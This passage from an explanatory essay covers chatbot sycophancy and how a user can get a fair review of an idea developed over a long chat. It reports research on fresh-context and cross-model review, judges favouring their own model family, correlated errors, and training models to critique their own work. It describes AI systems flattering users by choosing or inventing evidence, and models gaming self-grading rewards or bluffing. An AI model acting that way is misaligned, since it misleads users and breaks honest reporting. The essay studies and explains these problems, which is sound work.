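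If she states the true hypothesis, the chatbot reports evidence for the falsehood only when both pieces point that way, which happens 16% of the time. Combining the two cases gives the chance that the next piece of evidence supports the falsehood, where q is her current belief in it:

P(next piece supports the falsehood) = 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

This exceeds one half when q is above about 0.71. The evidence then tends to make her more certain of the falsehood, although every statement she reads is true, so an early run of bad luck can start a self-sustaining process. At lower values of q, the evidence tends to bring her back to the truth.

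Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several levels of flattery. Even when the chatbot flattered the simulated user in only 10% of rounds, she reached 99% certainty in a falsehood more often than with an impartial chatbot. When it flattered her in every round and could also invent evidence, she reached that certainty in half of the conversations.

A warned user in the model knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and estimates how often it does so. Warned users were misled far less often than unwarned ones, but some risk remained. That risk must be small on average, because a rational user with an accurate picture of the chatbot is wrong only about 1% of the time when she is 99% sure. A chatbot that flattered by choosing which true evidence to present misled warned users more often than one that invented evidence, probably because selective evidence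 is harder to detect.

Real users have less accurate beliefs about their chatbots, and may not act on their suspicions. Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was being sycophantic but continued anyway.

The model is highly simplified, since its user has only one source of information and the question has only two possible answers. The model shows that selective confirmation can mislead a careful person, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

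Selective confirmation could easily affect the trust ledger. The chatbot might ask the manager for examples of volunteers who felt over-thanked and under-used, and she could supply five real ones. It might add accurate findings about people who enjoy responsibility at work. All of this would be true, but it wouldn't show how many under-used volunteers stayed for years. She could avoid the problem by using a rule to choose the evidence, such as listing everyone who volunteered last year, whether or not they left.

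### Advice for someone who thinks they have a breakthrough

Asking the same chatbot again in the same conversation is the least useful check, for reasons the Brooks case illustrates. Adler recommends that companies prompt users to end long chats and start new ones. Measuring how much a new conversation improves the chatbot's judgment requires controlled tests.

The user should then write the claim in one or two sentences without any terms the conversation invented. For the trust ledger, this might be "Volunteers with little responsibility leave sooner than others who work the same hours." If no definite claim remains without those terms, the framework has probably renamed something familiar. If one does remain, it will usually be narrower than the framework and easier to test.

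It also helps to look for earlier versions of the idea by asking "Who has already proposed this, and what is the best existing explanation?" The answer should include names and publications that the user can look up, whereas a model can easily answer "Is this new?" with a yes. If someone has already tested the idea, a person who runs a food bank can use the results.

In a good test, the new idea and its best rival predict different results. Suppose the rival explanation is that volunteers leave when their circumstances change, such as when they graduate or start a new job. Both ideas could explain why students leave in May, so those departures don't help the manager choose between them. But the trust ledger also predicts that under-used volunteers will leave sooner even when nothing else in their lives has changed. The manager should write down this prediction, and the result that would make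 her drop the idea, before she looks at her records. Otherwise she and the chatbot could explain any result as another special case.

Some worthwhile ideas don't make new predictions. If an idea explains known facts more simply, the user can ask which facts the old explanation accounts for badly and whether the new one accounts for them better. If the idea is a theorem, a computer can check the proof, within the limits described earlier.

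Experts are more likely to answer a short, specific question than to read a complete framework. The manager could send her one-sentence claim to an experienced volunteer coordinator and ask what would have to be true of the records if the claim were right. Specialists may also ignore a correct claim because it doesn't interest them, so their silence doesn't show whether the claim is true.

In rare cases, someone loses sleep over a discovery, feels responsible for saving the world with it, or hides it from family on a chatbot's advice. They should then talk to a doctor or someone they trust before doing any more work on the theory, even if it might be right.

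## Taking the judgement out of the conversation

The food bank manager could ask the same model or a different one to judge the trust ledger outside the conversation that produced it. A fresh-context review takes place in a new conversation that contains the work but not the earlier exchange. The table shows how each remedy should affect the possible causes of an inflated score.

| Possible cause | Same model, new conversation | Different model, new conversation |
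|---|---|---|
| Preference for its own style | Remains | Weaker, especially with another company's model |
| Place in the assistant's turn | Gone | Gone |
| Commitment to earlier praise | Gone | Gone |
| Deference to the user | Remains if anything shows what she hopes for | Remains if anything shows what she hopes for |
| One-sided context | Gone, unless her summary is one-sided | Gone, unless her summary is one-sided |
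| Lack of knowledge | Remains | Remains if both models lack the same knowledge |

### Song's test of fresh-context review

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports the most direct test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or an important omission. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

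Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, if a reviewer reports four problems and two of them match planted errors, precision is 50%. If there were five planted errors, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by objecting to everything, because precision would be too low.

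| Type of review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, first review | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New conversation, with the request | The work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

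The first version of Song's paper, from March 2026, reported that the fresh review beat all three alternatives. But it tested only the first of the three runs for statistical significance, and it wrongly claimed that the ranking was the same in every run. The fresh review came first only in the first run, with an F1 of 37.2%. Its F1 in the other two runs was 25.0% and 23.7%.

Song later excluded one run of the single same-conversation review because the script that wrote the results files contained 92% of that run's findings word for word, and Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. Without that run, the fresh review's lead over a single same-conversation review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Its lead over a fresh reviewer that also saw the request is borderline (p = 0.057). Only its lead over a second review in the same conversation is robust (p = 0.004).

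The study therefore suggests that the manager, having received an 8 at turn 32, should ask for her next verdict in a new conversation, but it doesn't establish that she would have done better to ask for the first one there. The model wrote its second reviews in Korean and its fresh reviews in English, which weakens even the evidence for moving the next verdict. It may review better in English, but the program that matched findings to errors used Korean keywords and may have missed some correct English findings.

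Song also measured how well the model found planted errors, which differs from judging an idea. A contradiction in a tutorial has a definite location, but the trust ledger's main fault could be a false assumption that every sentence relies on.

Nobody else seems to have repeated this comparison, but two earlier findings are consistent with its result. GPT-3.5's essay scores were closer to human scores without the conversation history, and GPT-5 judged its own code more accurately when it appeared in a user's message. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent, recommends reviewing code in a new context because the model won't be biased towards code it has just written, though this is advice rather than a measured result.

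*QED* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents that writes mathematical proofs, reports a similar experience. A model that wrote and checked a proof in one session tended to accept its own arguments. Separate sessions removed the shared history, but the model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. We would expect this if some of the problem comes from the model's knowledge and habits of reasoning, which a new conversation doesn't change.

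### A fresh reviewer can be too harsh

A model may also be unfairly critical of its own work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A reviewer then saw each problem and solution, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a critique. After a rejection, Gemini could revise its solution once.

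| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The same Gemini model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 |

Gemini rejected 35% of its own correct answers, so it showed little sign of favouring its own work. It differed from gpt-oss-20b mostly in being stricter. The two were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 for Gemini and 0.77 for gpt-oss-20b. When a reviewer can only accept or reject, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it rejects and the share of right answers it accepts. Tanveer also counted unreadable reviews as acceptances, and 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, which made it seem more lenient.

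The improvement with gpt-oss-20b, from 52 to 64, was statistically significant, but the improvement with self-review and the gap between the two reviewers were not.

A strict reviewer can do harm if the author acts on its mistaken objections. Gemini kept its answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections, and the three answers it changed all became wrong. The manager could similarly damage a sound idea if she revises the trust ledger to satisfy every objection. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. Its guide suggests asking only for problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

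### What a newcomer doesn't know

A new reviewer may object to things the original conversation had already settled. It may take "responsibility" to mean working longer hours, when the manager means making decisions without asking her. It may suggest that volunteers run the cold store, even if safety rules allow only trained staff to do so. And it may spend half its answer on travel costs, even if she has already ruled them out as a problem because most volunteers live nearby.

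Missing information may have affected Tanveer's results too. To stay within a usage limit, Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions. The reviewers may have mistakenly rejected some of these because they couldn't see the beginning.

More background doesn't always help, though. Song's fresh reviewers did no better when they also saw the original request, and may have done worse. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up with other models, found that withholding the request made almost no difference to the strongest reviewer. The F1 scores of two weaker reviewers rose by 2 to 3 points without the request, but Song didn't test whether those gains could be due to chance.

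A reviewer needs more context to judge a theory than to spot a contradiction in a tutorial, because a theory depends more heavily on its definitions. The manager should therefore supply them. For new coding sessions, Anthropic similarly recommends a self-contained written specification that includes what is out of scope. For the trust ledger, a paragraph could cover the definitions, the constraints, and the explanations she has already rejected and why she rejected them. It should leave out everything the model said in the idea's favour.

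### Keeping the user's messages and dropping the model's

Another option is to copy the manager's own messages into the new conversation and leave out the replies. Huang and colleagues tested a version of this on real conversations by replacing every earlier assistant reply with a short placeholder. The quality of the model's next reply fell modestly, and in some variants of the test it stayed about the same. One reason is that 36.4% of the later user messages made sense by themselves.

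Using an AI judge, the researchers also found that 14% of GPT-5.2's replies wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply, such as an invented fact about a novel or a setting from old code. In the most common type of error, the model kept its earlier approach even though the user had asked for something else.

To check whether the length of the history caused the problem, the researchers replaced the earlier assistant replies with unrelated text of the same length in 96 cases of the three most common types. The problem disappeared in all 96. Some cases might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway, but this is good evidence that the content of the replies mattered more than their length. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "garbage text" in its earlier replies, treating text it hadn't written as its own.

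Dropping the model's replies would remove the praise at turn 8, but the manager's messages aren't neutral either. At turn 21 she mentions her board, which shows what she hopes to hear. If she had written "Yes, the third stage is exactly right", that message would pass on her approval of the model's idea without any of the reasoning. She should keep the messages that contain facts about her volunteers and leave out her reactions to the model. It is still unknown whether this method makes verdicts on ideas fairer.

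### How the old conversation can influence the new one

Some chatbots store facts about a user and add them to the model's context in later conversations. Before the manager types anything, the context might include a note that she runs a food bank and is excited about a framework called the trust ledger.

Such notes can make a model more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They asked five models for advice on personal conflicts and measured how often the replies failed to point out that the person asking had done something wrong. Adding a memory profile (a short summary of what the chatbot knew about the user) raised this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant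 change.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the model should have questioned the claim. Placing a profile of the invented user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised it. Long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly, so personal information seems to matter more than the length of the text before the message.

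Neither study used a profile that mentioned the idea under review, so the effect on a review of the trust ledger could be larger or smaller than the studies found. The manager can avoid the problem by turning off memory or using a temporary chat, if her chatbot has one.

Her own description of the idea can have a similar effect. If she asks the original chatbot to write a summary for the new conversation, the summary will come from the same model that gave the ledger an 8. It may describe the ledger as a novel framework and omit the awkward facts, so the new reviewer would start with a one-sided case.

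Writing in the third person may help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which models agreed more readily with beliefs stated in the first person than with similar beliefs attributed to someone else, so "One proposed explanation is" is safer than "I've discovered". But if the manager pretended that a rival wrote the framework and asked the model to tear it apart, that would push the model toward a negative verdict, much as "be brutally honest" does.

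### Asking a different model

Google's Gemini judged Allan Brooks's ideas more accurately than ChatGPT had, but both the conversation and the model had changed, so his case doesn't show which made the difference. Song's follow-up came closer to separating the two effects by having three other models review the 30 pieces of work in new conversations. When the reviewers saw only the work, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.1%, compared with 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had written it. This difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 27.0%.

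The results varied more by type of work. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude on the tutorials, with an F1 of 40.7% against 24.5%, but worse on the code, with 29.8% against 40.7%. The language of the reviews doesn't seem to explain the tutorial result, since Claude's same-conversation reviews were also in Korean and scored only 22.3%. A framework about volunteers is closer to a tutorial than to code, which is a tentative reason to try another model, but Song didn't test these differences for significance.

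A fresh Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found more errors than two fresh Claude reviews. In the first run, which was Claude's best, the mixed pair found 85 of the 150 errors and the Claude pair found 64 (p = 0.006). Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 45% and 57% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30% and 43%. The gain could have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one, because in the first run GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself and the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews.

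Another model can also raise false alarms because it doesn't know a relevant fact. Song attributed about 9% of the other models' false alarms to this. Often, the reviewer thought a real feature of Claude's tools didn't exist. The manager should check any objection that depends on a fact about charities or her own organisation.

The second model also has to be capable enough to detect the flaw. Llama 3.1 8B could solve almost none of Tanveer's problems, and its reviews changed none of the 100 final answers. A free or older chatbot might approve of the trust ledger because it can't find what is wrong with it.

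### Models may favour their own family

Switching to another model in the same family, such as from one Claude model to another, may not remove a preference for the original model's work. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of nine AI judges with human ratings of 5,364 replies. After allowing for the quality of each reply and how generously each judge scored overall, they found that GPT and Claude models gave higher scores to replies from other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral models did not.

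The effects were small. For self-preference, they were comparable to a difference of 0.02 on a scale where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.00. A difference that size could change the order of two similar replies but wouldn't make a bad idea score as well as a good one.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a somewhat clearer preference in four families of open models. No judge rated its own text. The researchers kept the family that wrote the answers the same and compared the judges:

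family preference = support from the same family's judge − average support from the other families' judges

For example, the judge from the Yi family gave Yi answers 49.7% support in paired comparisons, while the other judges gave them 42.1%, a preference of 7.6 percentage points. Comparing the Yi judge's support for Yi answers with its support for other answers would have hidden this preference, because the Yi answers were weaker. The judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

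Much of this preference was associated with familiar wording. When the researchers adjusted for how predictable the text was to each judge, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, but it fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour text they find predictable. The models in this study are old, but Ansari and colleagues found a similar preference for the judge's own family in much newer ones.

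The manager should therefore take an idea she developed with a Claude model to a model from another company, not just to a larger Claude. Rewriting the summary in her own plain words may help for the same reason, since it would remove some of the phrasing familiar to related models.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

A model from another company might not prefer the ledger's wording but still miss its central flaw. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make similar mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. According to Song's summary of the study, when two models both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

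This limits the value of asking a panel of models. Researchers estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is equivalent to n independent judges if their errors are unrelated (r = 0), and to a single judge if they always make the same mistakes (r = 1).

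*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of replies whose better reply was already known.

| Study | Panel | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
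| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok is the most relevant to the manager, because people are likely to consult models like these for a second opinion. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their mistakes overlapped heavily. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's models shared with one another. Switching to another company's model may therefore reduce favouritism without making the second opinion much more independent.

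A more independent panel isn't always more accurate, because weak judges add different errors but also more of them. On the same test, the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven, even though the mixed panel had more independent judges. On a harder set of questions about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

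Even unanimous approval can be misleading. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. On each of Kohli's three language datasets, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel. *RoPoLL* (2026) similarly found that the benefit of adding judges levelled off at about three, though it measured how closely their scores agreed, which partly reflects real differences in quality.

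These tests had known answers, unlike a theory about volunteers. Forecasting is a little closer to judging such a theory, because nobody knows the answer when they make the prediction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

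Shared errors greatly reduce what a second approval tells the manager. In the earlier example with invented figures, one approval from a fairly good judge raised the chance that an ambitious framework was sound from 2% to 6%. A second approval from an equally good, independent judge would raise it to 16%. But if the second model approved 80% of the unsound frameworks that the first had approved, and 95% of the sound ones, the chance would be only about 7%:

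P(sound, given two passes) = (0.02 × 0.90 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.07

A specific objection from the second model can still be useful, because the manager can check it without knowing how independent the two models are. She should therefore use the second model mainly to collect objections, and should give little weight to another high score.

### A review procedure for the trust ledger

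The following procedure combines these precautions. It is a reasonable way to use the evidence, but nobody has tested the whole sequence on ideas with known outcomes.

The manager begins by opening a new conversation with memory turned off. She then sends a neutral description of the main claim, such as this one:

> A food bank wants to know why its volunteers leave. One proposed explanation is that volunteers with little responsibility leave sooner than others who work the same hours. "Responsibility" means making decisions without asking a supervisor. Students leave every May, whatever their role. Most volunteers live nearby, so travel is unlikely to be the main reason. What is the strongest objection to this explanation? What result in a year of volunteer records would show that it is wrong?

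The message includes the definition of responsibility and the awkward fact about students. It doesn't name an author or mention the board, the earlier rating or the phrase "trust ledger". It also leaves out the four stages of disengagement, which need a separate review because the main claim could be right even if the stages are wrong.

She asks for an objection and a test because a score alone gives her nothing to check. She will probably get an objection even if the idea is sound, so it counts against the idea only if she can't answer it.

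The model might object that new volunteers usually have little responsibility and that newcomers often leave early whatever their responsibilities. Length of service could then explain the whole pattern. The model might suggest testing this by comparing people who joined in the same month and worked similar hours. If those with little responsibility stayed as long as the others, the records would count against her explanation.

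The manager now writes a reply, with the original chatbot's help if she likes. She then opens another new conversation to have the reply judged, because the model in each earlier conversation has already taken a side. She pastes in the claim, the objection and the reply without saying who wrote them, and asks whether the reply answers the objection fully, partly or not at all.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) supports judging each exchange separately. In that study, an AI judge assessed several comments on the same scientific paper in one conversation. Once it decided that a reviewer was discussing the wrong paper, it assumed the same of the reviewer's later comments, even when they were clearly about the right paper. A judge that has just dismissed one of the manager's replies might likewise judge the next one unfairly.

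The original chatbot might propose the reply "Newcomers haven't yet built up a balance in their trust ledger." This restates the objection in the framework's own terms without answering it. A better reply would be "Among the 20 people who joined last September, the six who ran their own shifts stayed an average of four months longer than the rest." A good judge should point out that even this is only a partial answer, because the manager may have given shifts to the people who already seemed most committed.

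The order of the texts can also affect the verdict. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges changed their choice in 55.4% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the two answers. The manager can run the check twice, with the objection first in one run and the reply first in the other. If the verdicts conflict, she should treat the question as open.

Finally, she can give the same neutral description to a capable model from another company. If its reply also includes the problem of new volunteers, she has a good reason to look at her records, though the second reply adds less evidence than an independent one would, because the models may share habits of thought. If the reply includes the possibility that people who plan to leave soon may turn down responsibility, she has a new problem to investigate. Low responsibility would then be a sign that someone was about to leave, and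 giving people more of it might not persuade them to stay.

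## Training models to criticise what they wrote

The food bank manager currently has to leave the conversation to get a fairer review of the trust ledger. Developers could remove that need by training models to judge their own work soundly in the conversation that produced it. Training has already made models much better at correcting planted mistakes and at scoring their own mathematical proofs. But in both cases the training relied on known answers, and nobody seems to have trained a model to judge ideas it developed with a user over a long conversation.

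### Learning from examples of self-correction

A model with the self-correction blind spot corrects a user's error but not the same error in its own turn. Tsui traced this to the example replies that developers use for fine-tuning. People who write or select these examples prefer polished answers, so the model rarely sees an assistant make a mistake and then fix it. Tsui counted words and phrases such as "wait", "however" and "hold on" in five collections of ordinary examples. The median example contained none, and at least 95% contained no more than one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

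Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, which shrank the model's blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems. It seems to have learned to check its work in general.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can shrink when a model corrects more of its own errors or fewer of the user's, and both changes happened here.

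| Type of problem | Error in user's turn, before | After | Error in model's turn, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% right | 67.8% | 13.6% right | 61.9% |
| School mathematics | 65.2% right | 55.6% | 1.9% right | 36.3% |

The improvement is real, because most of the change came from the model correcting more errors in its own turn. But the remaining blind spot of 9% on trivial questions is low partly because the model became worse at correcting the user's errors. Without that decline, it would be 22%.

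Adding the word "Wait" worked even better than training. When Tsui put it after the planted error in the assistant's turn, the average blind spot of 14 models fell by 89.3%. Their accuracy rose from 49.9% to 95.7% on trivial questions and from 18.3% to 79.6% on school mathematics. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

The manager can't easily copy this trick, because Tsui put "Wait" in the assistant's turn and a chatbot user can write only in her own. If she sends "Wait" as a message, the model may respond as if she were unhappy with the answer. She would then be testing how it reacts to pressure, much as she would by asking "Are you sure?"

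### Why a framework is harder than a sum

Every problem in Tsui's test contained an error, so prompting the model to look for errors could hardly do harm. But a reviewer also has to leave correct work alone. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that prompts based on "wait" made models object to more false statements, but sometimes also to more true ones. The damage may be limited. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), adding "Wait" after a correct step made one reasoning model revise the step about 8 to 9 percentage points more often than adding a neutral filler word did, and further training did not strengthen the effect.

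In Tsui's test, "Wait" also came straight after the mistake, which showed the model where to look. If the trust ledger rests on a bad assumption from turn 10, everything the model wrote up to turn 30 builds on it, and a "Wait" after the summary doesn't point back to that assumption. The models could already answer most of the test questions correctly, whereas a chatbot may not have the information to explain why volunteers leave.

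Models can also learn to criticise themselves more often without getting better at correcting their mistakes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on replies that began off topic, admitted the mistake and then answered properly. They then tested the model while steering its activations to push it off topic. The more of these examples it had seen, the more often it tried to correct itself, but its attempts did not succeed more often. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the steering continued while the model tried to recover, which may have made success nearly impossible. Still, a chatbot could learn to write "Wait, let me reconsider" and then call the same idea strong again.

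### Weakening loyalty to an earlier choice

Training a model to correct its errors is different from training it to stop favouring an option just because it chose that option. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* describes a way to remove this bias from four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, by training them on only 2,500 examples. In 2,000 of them, a feature such as a modular design appears once in the option the model chose and once in an option it rejected, and the model learns to assess the feature the same way in both cases. The other 500 train the model to rely on the facts it was given about each option.

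In the main test, each model chose one of five invented candidates and then explained neutral features of the candidates. GPT-4o scored how favourable each explanation was, from −5 to +5. Before training, GPT-4o mini's explanations averaged 1.76 for the candidate it chose and −2.54 for the ones it rejected. After training, the averages were 0.13 and −0.10. Across the four models, the gap between the two averages shrank by 94.3% on average.

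In another test, which asked the models to recall which features belonged to which option, the bias fell by 81.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the training made GPT-4o mini more even-handed partly by making it worse at remembering its own choice. Its accuracy on good features of rejected options rose from 34.0% to 53.4%, but its accuracy on good features of the chosen option fell from 66.1% to 46.6%.

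Asking the untrained models to reason step by step reduced the bias in their explanations by 88.2%, almost as much as the training did. But it made the recall bias worse on average.

Training like this might stop the chatbot from treating the four stages of disengagement as a strength just because it had proposed them. But the training doesn't address whether volunteers really go through four stages. The researchers acknowledge that real decisions rarely come with a tidy list of features.

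### Rewarding a critic for being right

Reinforcement learning is a more direct approach. The model produces many responses, each receives a reward, and training makes the kinds of response with high rewards more likely. The results depend heavily on what is rewarded. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies how rewards for checkable answers can teach small models to bluff, or make claims they can't support.

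Letting a model reward itself is especially risky. According to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model that grades its own answers can increase its reward either by writing better answers or by grading more generously. Ordinary training does not favour better answers over generous grading, so the model can end up approving almost everything.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, avoided this by starting from human judgements of mathematical proofs. Their method has four main steps:

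1. Mathematicians score a sample of proofs written by a model. A rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0.
2. A model called the verifier learns to list the problems in a proof and then give its own score. The closer its score is to the mathematicians' score, the higher its reward.
3. Another model, the meta-verifier, learns from expert ratings to check whether the problems in the verifier's list exist and justify its score.
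4. The model that writes the proofs learns to follow each one with an honest analysis and score of its own.

The meta-verifier is there to punish false criticism. Without it, a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, invent the reasons and still collect the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore multiplied the two parts:

verifier's reward = accuracy of its score × quality of its criticisms

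The reward is zero if the criticisms are worthless, even when the score is right. Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate.

The model that writes the proofs has a separate incentive to be honest about them:

author's reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × (accuracy of own score × quality of own analysis)

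The table applies this formula to four simple cases. It assumes that the analysis is sound whenever the model's score is right.

| Proof's score | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model whose proof fails receives 0.24 if it admits the failure and nothing if it claims the proof is correct. Rejecting a correct proof lowers the reward by 0.24. This part of the reward encourages only honest disclosure. But a correct proof scores much higher than an admitted failure, so the model is also trained to fix the flaws it finds before it finishes. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly found that training a model only to judge its own answers also improved the answers.

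Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Afterwards, Shao and colleagues had it attempt each of a set of olympiad problems 32 separate times and pick the best proof by its own scores. The proofs it picked were much better than its average proof. With far more computation, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it could usually identify the real flaws in proofs it failed to complete.

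This is the best evidence that a model can learn to judge its own work in the same conversation where it wrote it. Mathematicians checked the top proofs from the competitions, but the results of the test with 32 attempts are weaker evidence because the verifier judged them. The model had trained on that verifier's scores, so it may partly have learned which proofs the verifier scores highly.

Training on other tasks can also weaken a model's ability to check work. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that as models trained on tasks with checkable answers, they became better at judging whether a final answer was right, but sometimes worse at checking the steps. Their own plans could mislead them when they judged whether a reply followed instructions. If the reasoning included a plan to write exactly three bullet points, the model might pass a reply that contained four. A chatbot that has spent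 thirty turns on the trust ledger could likewise give the summary credit for things that it and the user intended but that are missing from the summary.

### Training critics of ideas

Unlike a proof, an idea may need to be tried before anyone can tell whether it is right. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro propose thousands of changes to machine learning programs, ran the changed programs, and recorded whether each result was better, worse or the same. They then trained two Qwen models to predict these outcomes, first by having them imitate written critiques and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 60.7% for the smaller model and from 36.4% to 63.3% for the larger one.

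Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.6% on the same test, but the comparison is unfair to Gemini. Bai and colleagues had sorted the examples by how hard they were for Gemini, and about two-thirds of those in the test were ones it had mislabelled in all eight attempts. The gains over the untrained Qwen models are more convincing. The critics also helped modestly in practice. When the smaller one chose which ideas to try, the programs' average score rose from 38.8 to 41.5, compared with 39.9 when Gemini chose.

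Bai and colleagues had another model rewrite each proposal as a neutral description, without the persuasive claims, before a critic saw it. This built a kind of fresh-context review into their system, so they did not test whether a critic could resist the original pitch. They also made the critics compare the old and new versions on a fixed set of criteria. When a critic could reason freely, reinforcement learning reduced its accuracy from 54.6% to 40.3%, apparently because it had learned shortcuts.

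Doing the same for theories of volunteering would be difficult. Bai and colleagues had about 28,000 outcomes and needed only a computer for each trial, whereas the manager would need a year of records to test one idea at one food bank.

For tasks without checkable answers, researchers usually rely on another model's judgement. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained a critic for creative writing and research reports. The critic comments on a draft, a second model revises it, and a judge model reads the draft, the comment and the revision together. The critic gets a higher reward if the weakness it identified was real, the second model followed its advice and that aspect of the text improved. It therefore shouldn't get credit when the second model ignores bad advice and improves the draft anyway.

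Kim and colleagues found that a trained critic with 8 billion parameters gave more useful feedback than an untrained model with 120 billion. They also found that larger untrained critics wrote comments that looked better but barely improved the revisions.

This method rewards advice that improves a draft, even if the advice doesn't test whether the draft's central claim is true. A critic could score well by making the trust ledger clearer and adding examples to each stage, without checking whether volunteers keep a ledger. *Critique-RL* (2025) treats the ability to tell good answers from bad as distinct from the ability to give helpful feedback, and trains them in separate stages. The method also depends on the judge, because a weakness counts as real only if the judge confirms it. If the judge rates the account metaphor as plausible, as the chatbot did, the critic won't learn to challenge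 it.

### Will a trained critic object to everything?

A model that learns to find faults may start finding them everywhere. This will probably happen if harsh comments are rewarded for being harsh, because harshness is easier to learn than good judgement. The reward has to depend on whether the criticism is correct.

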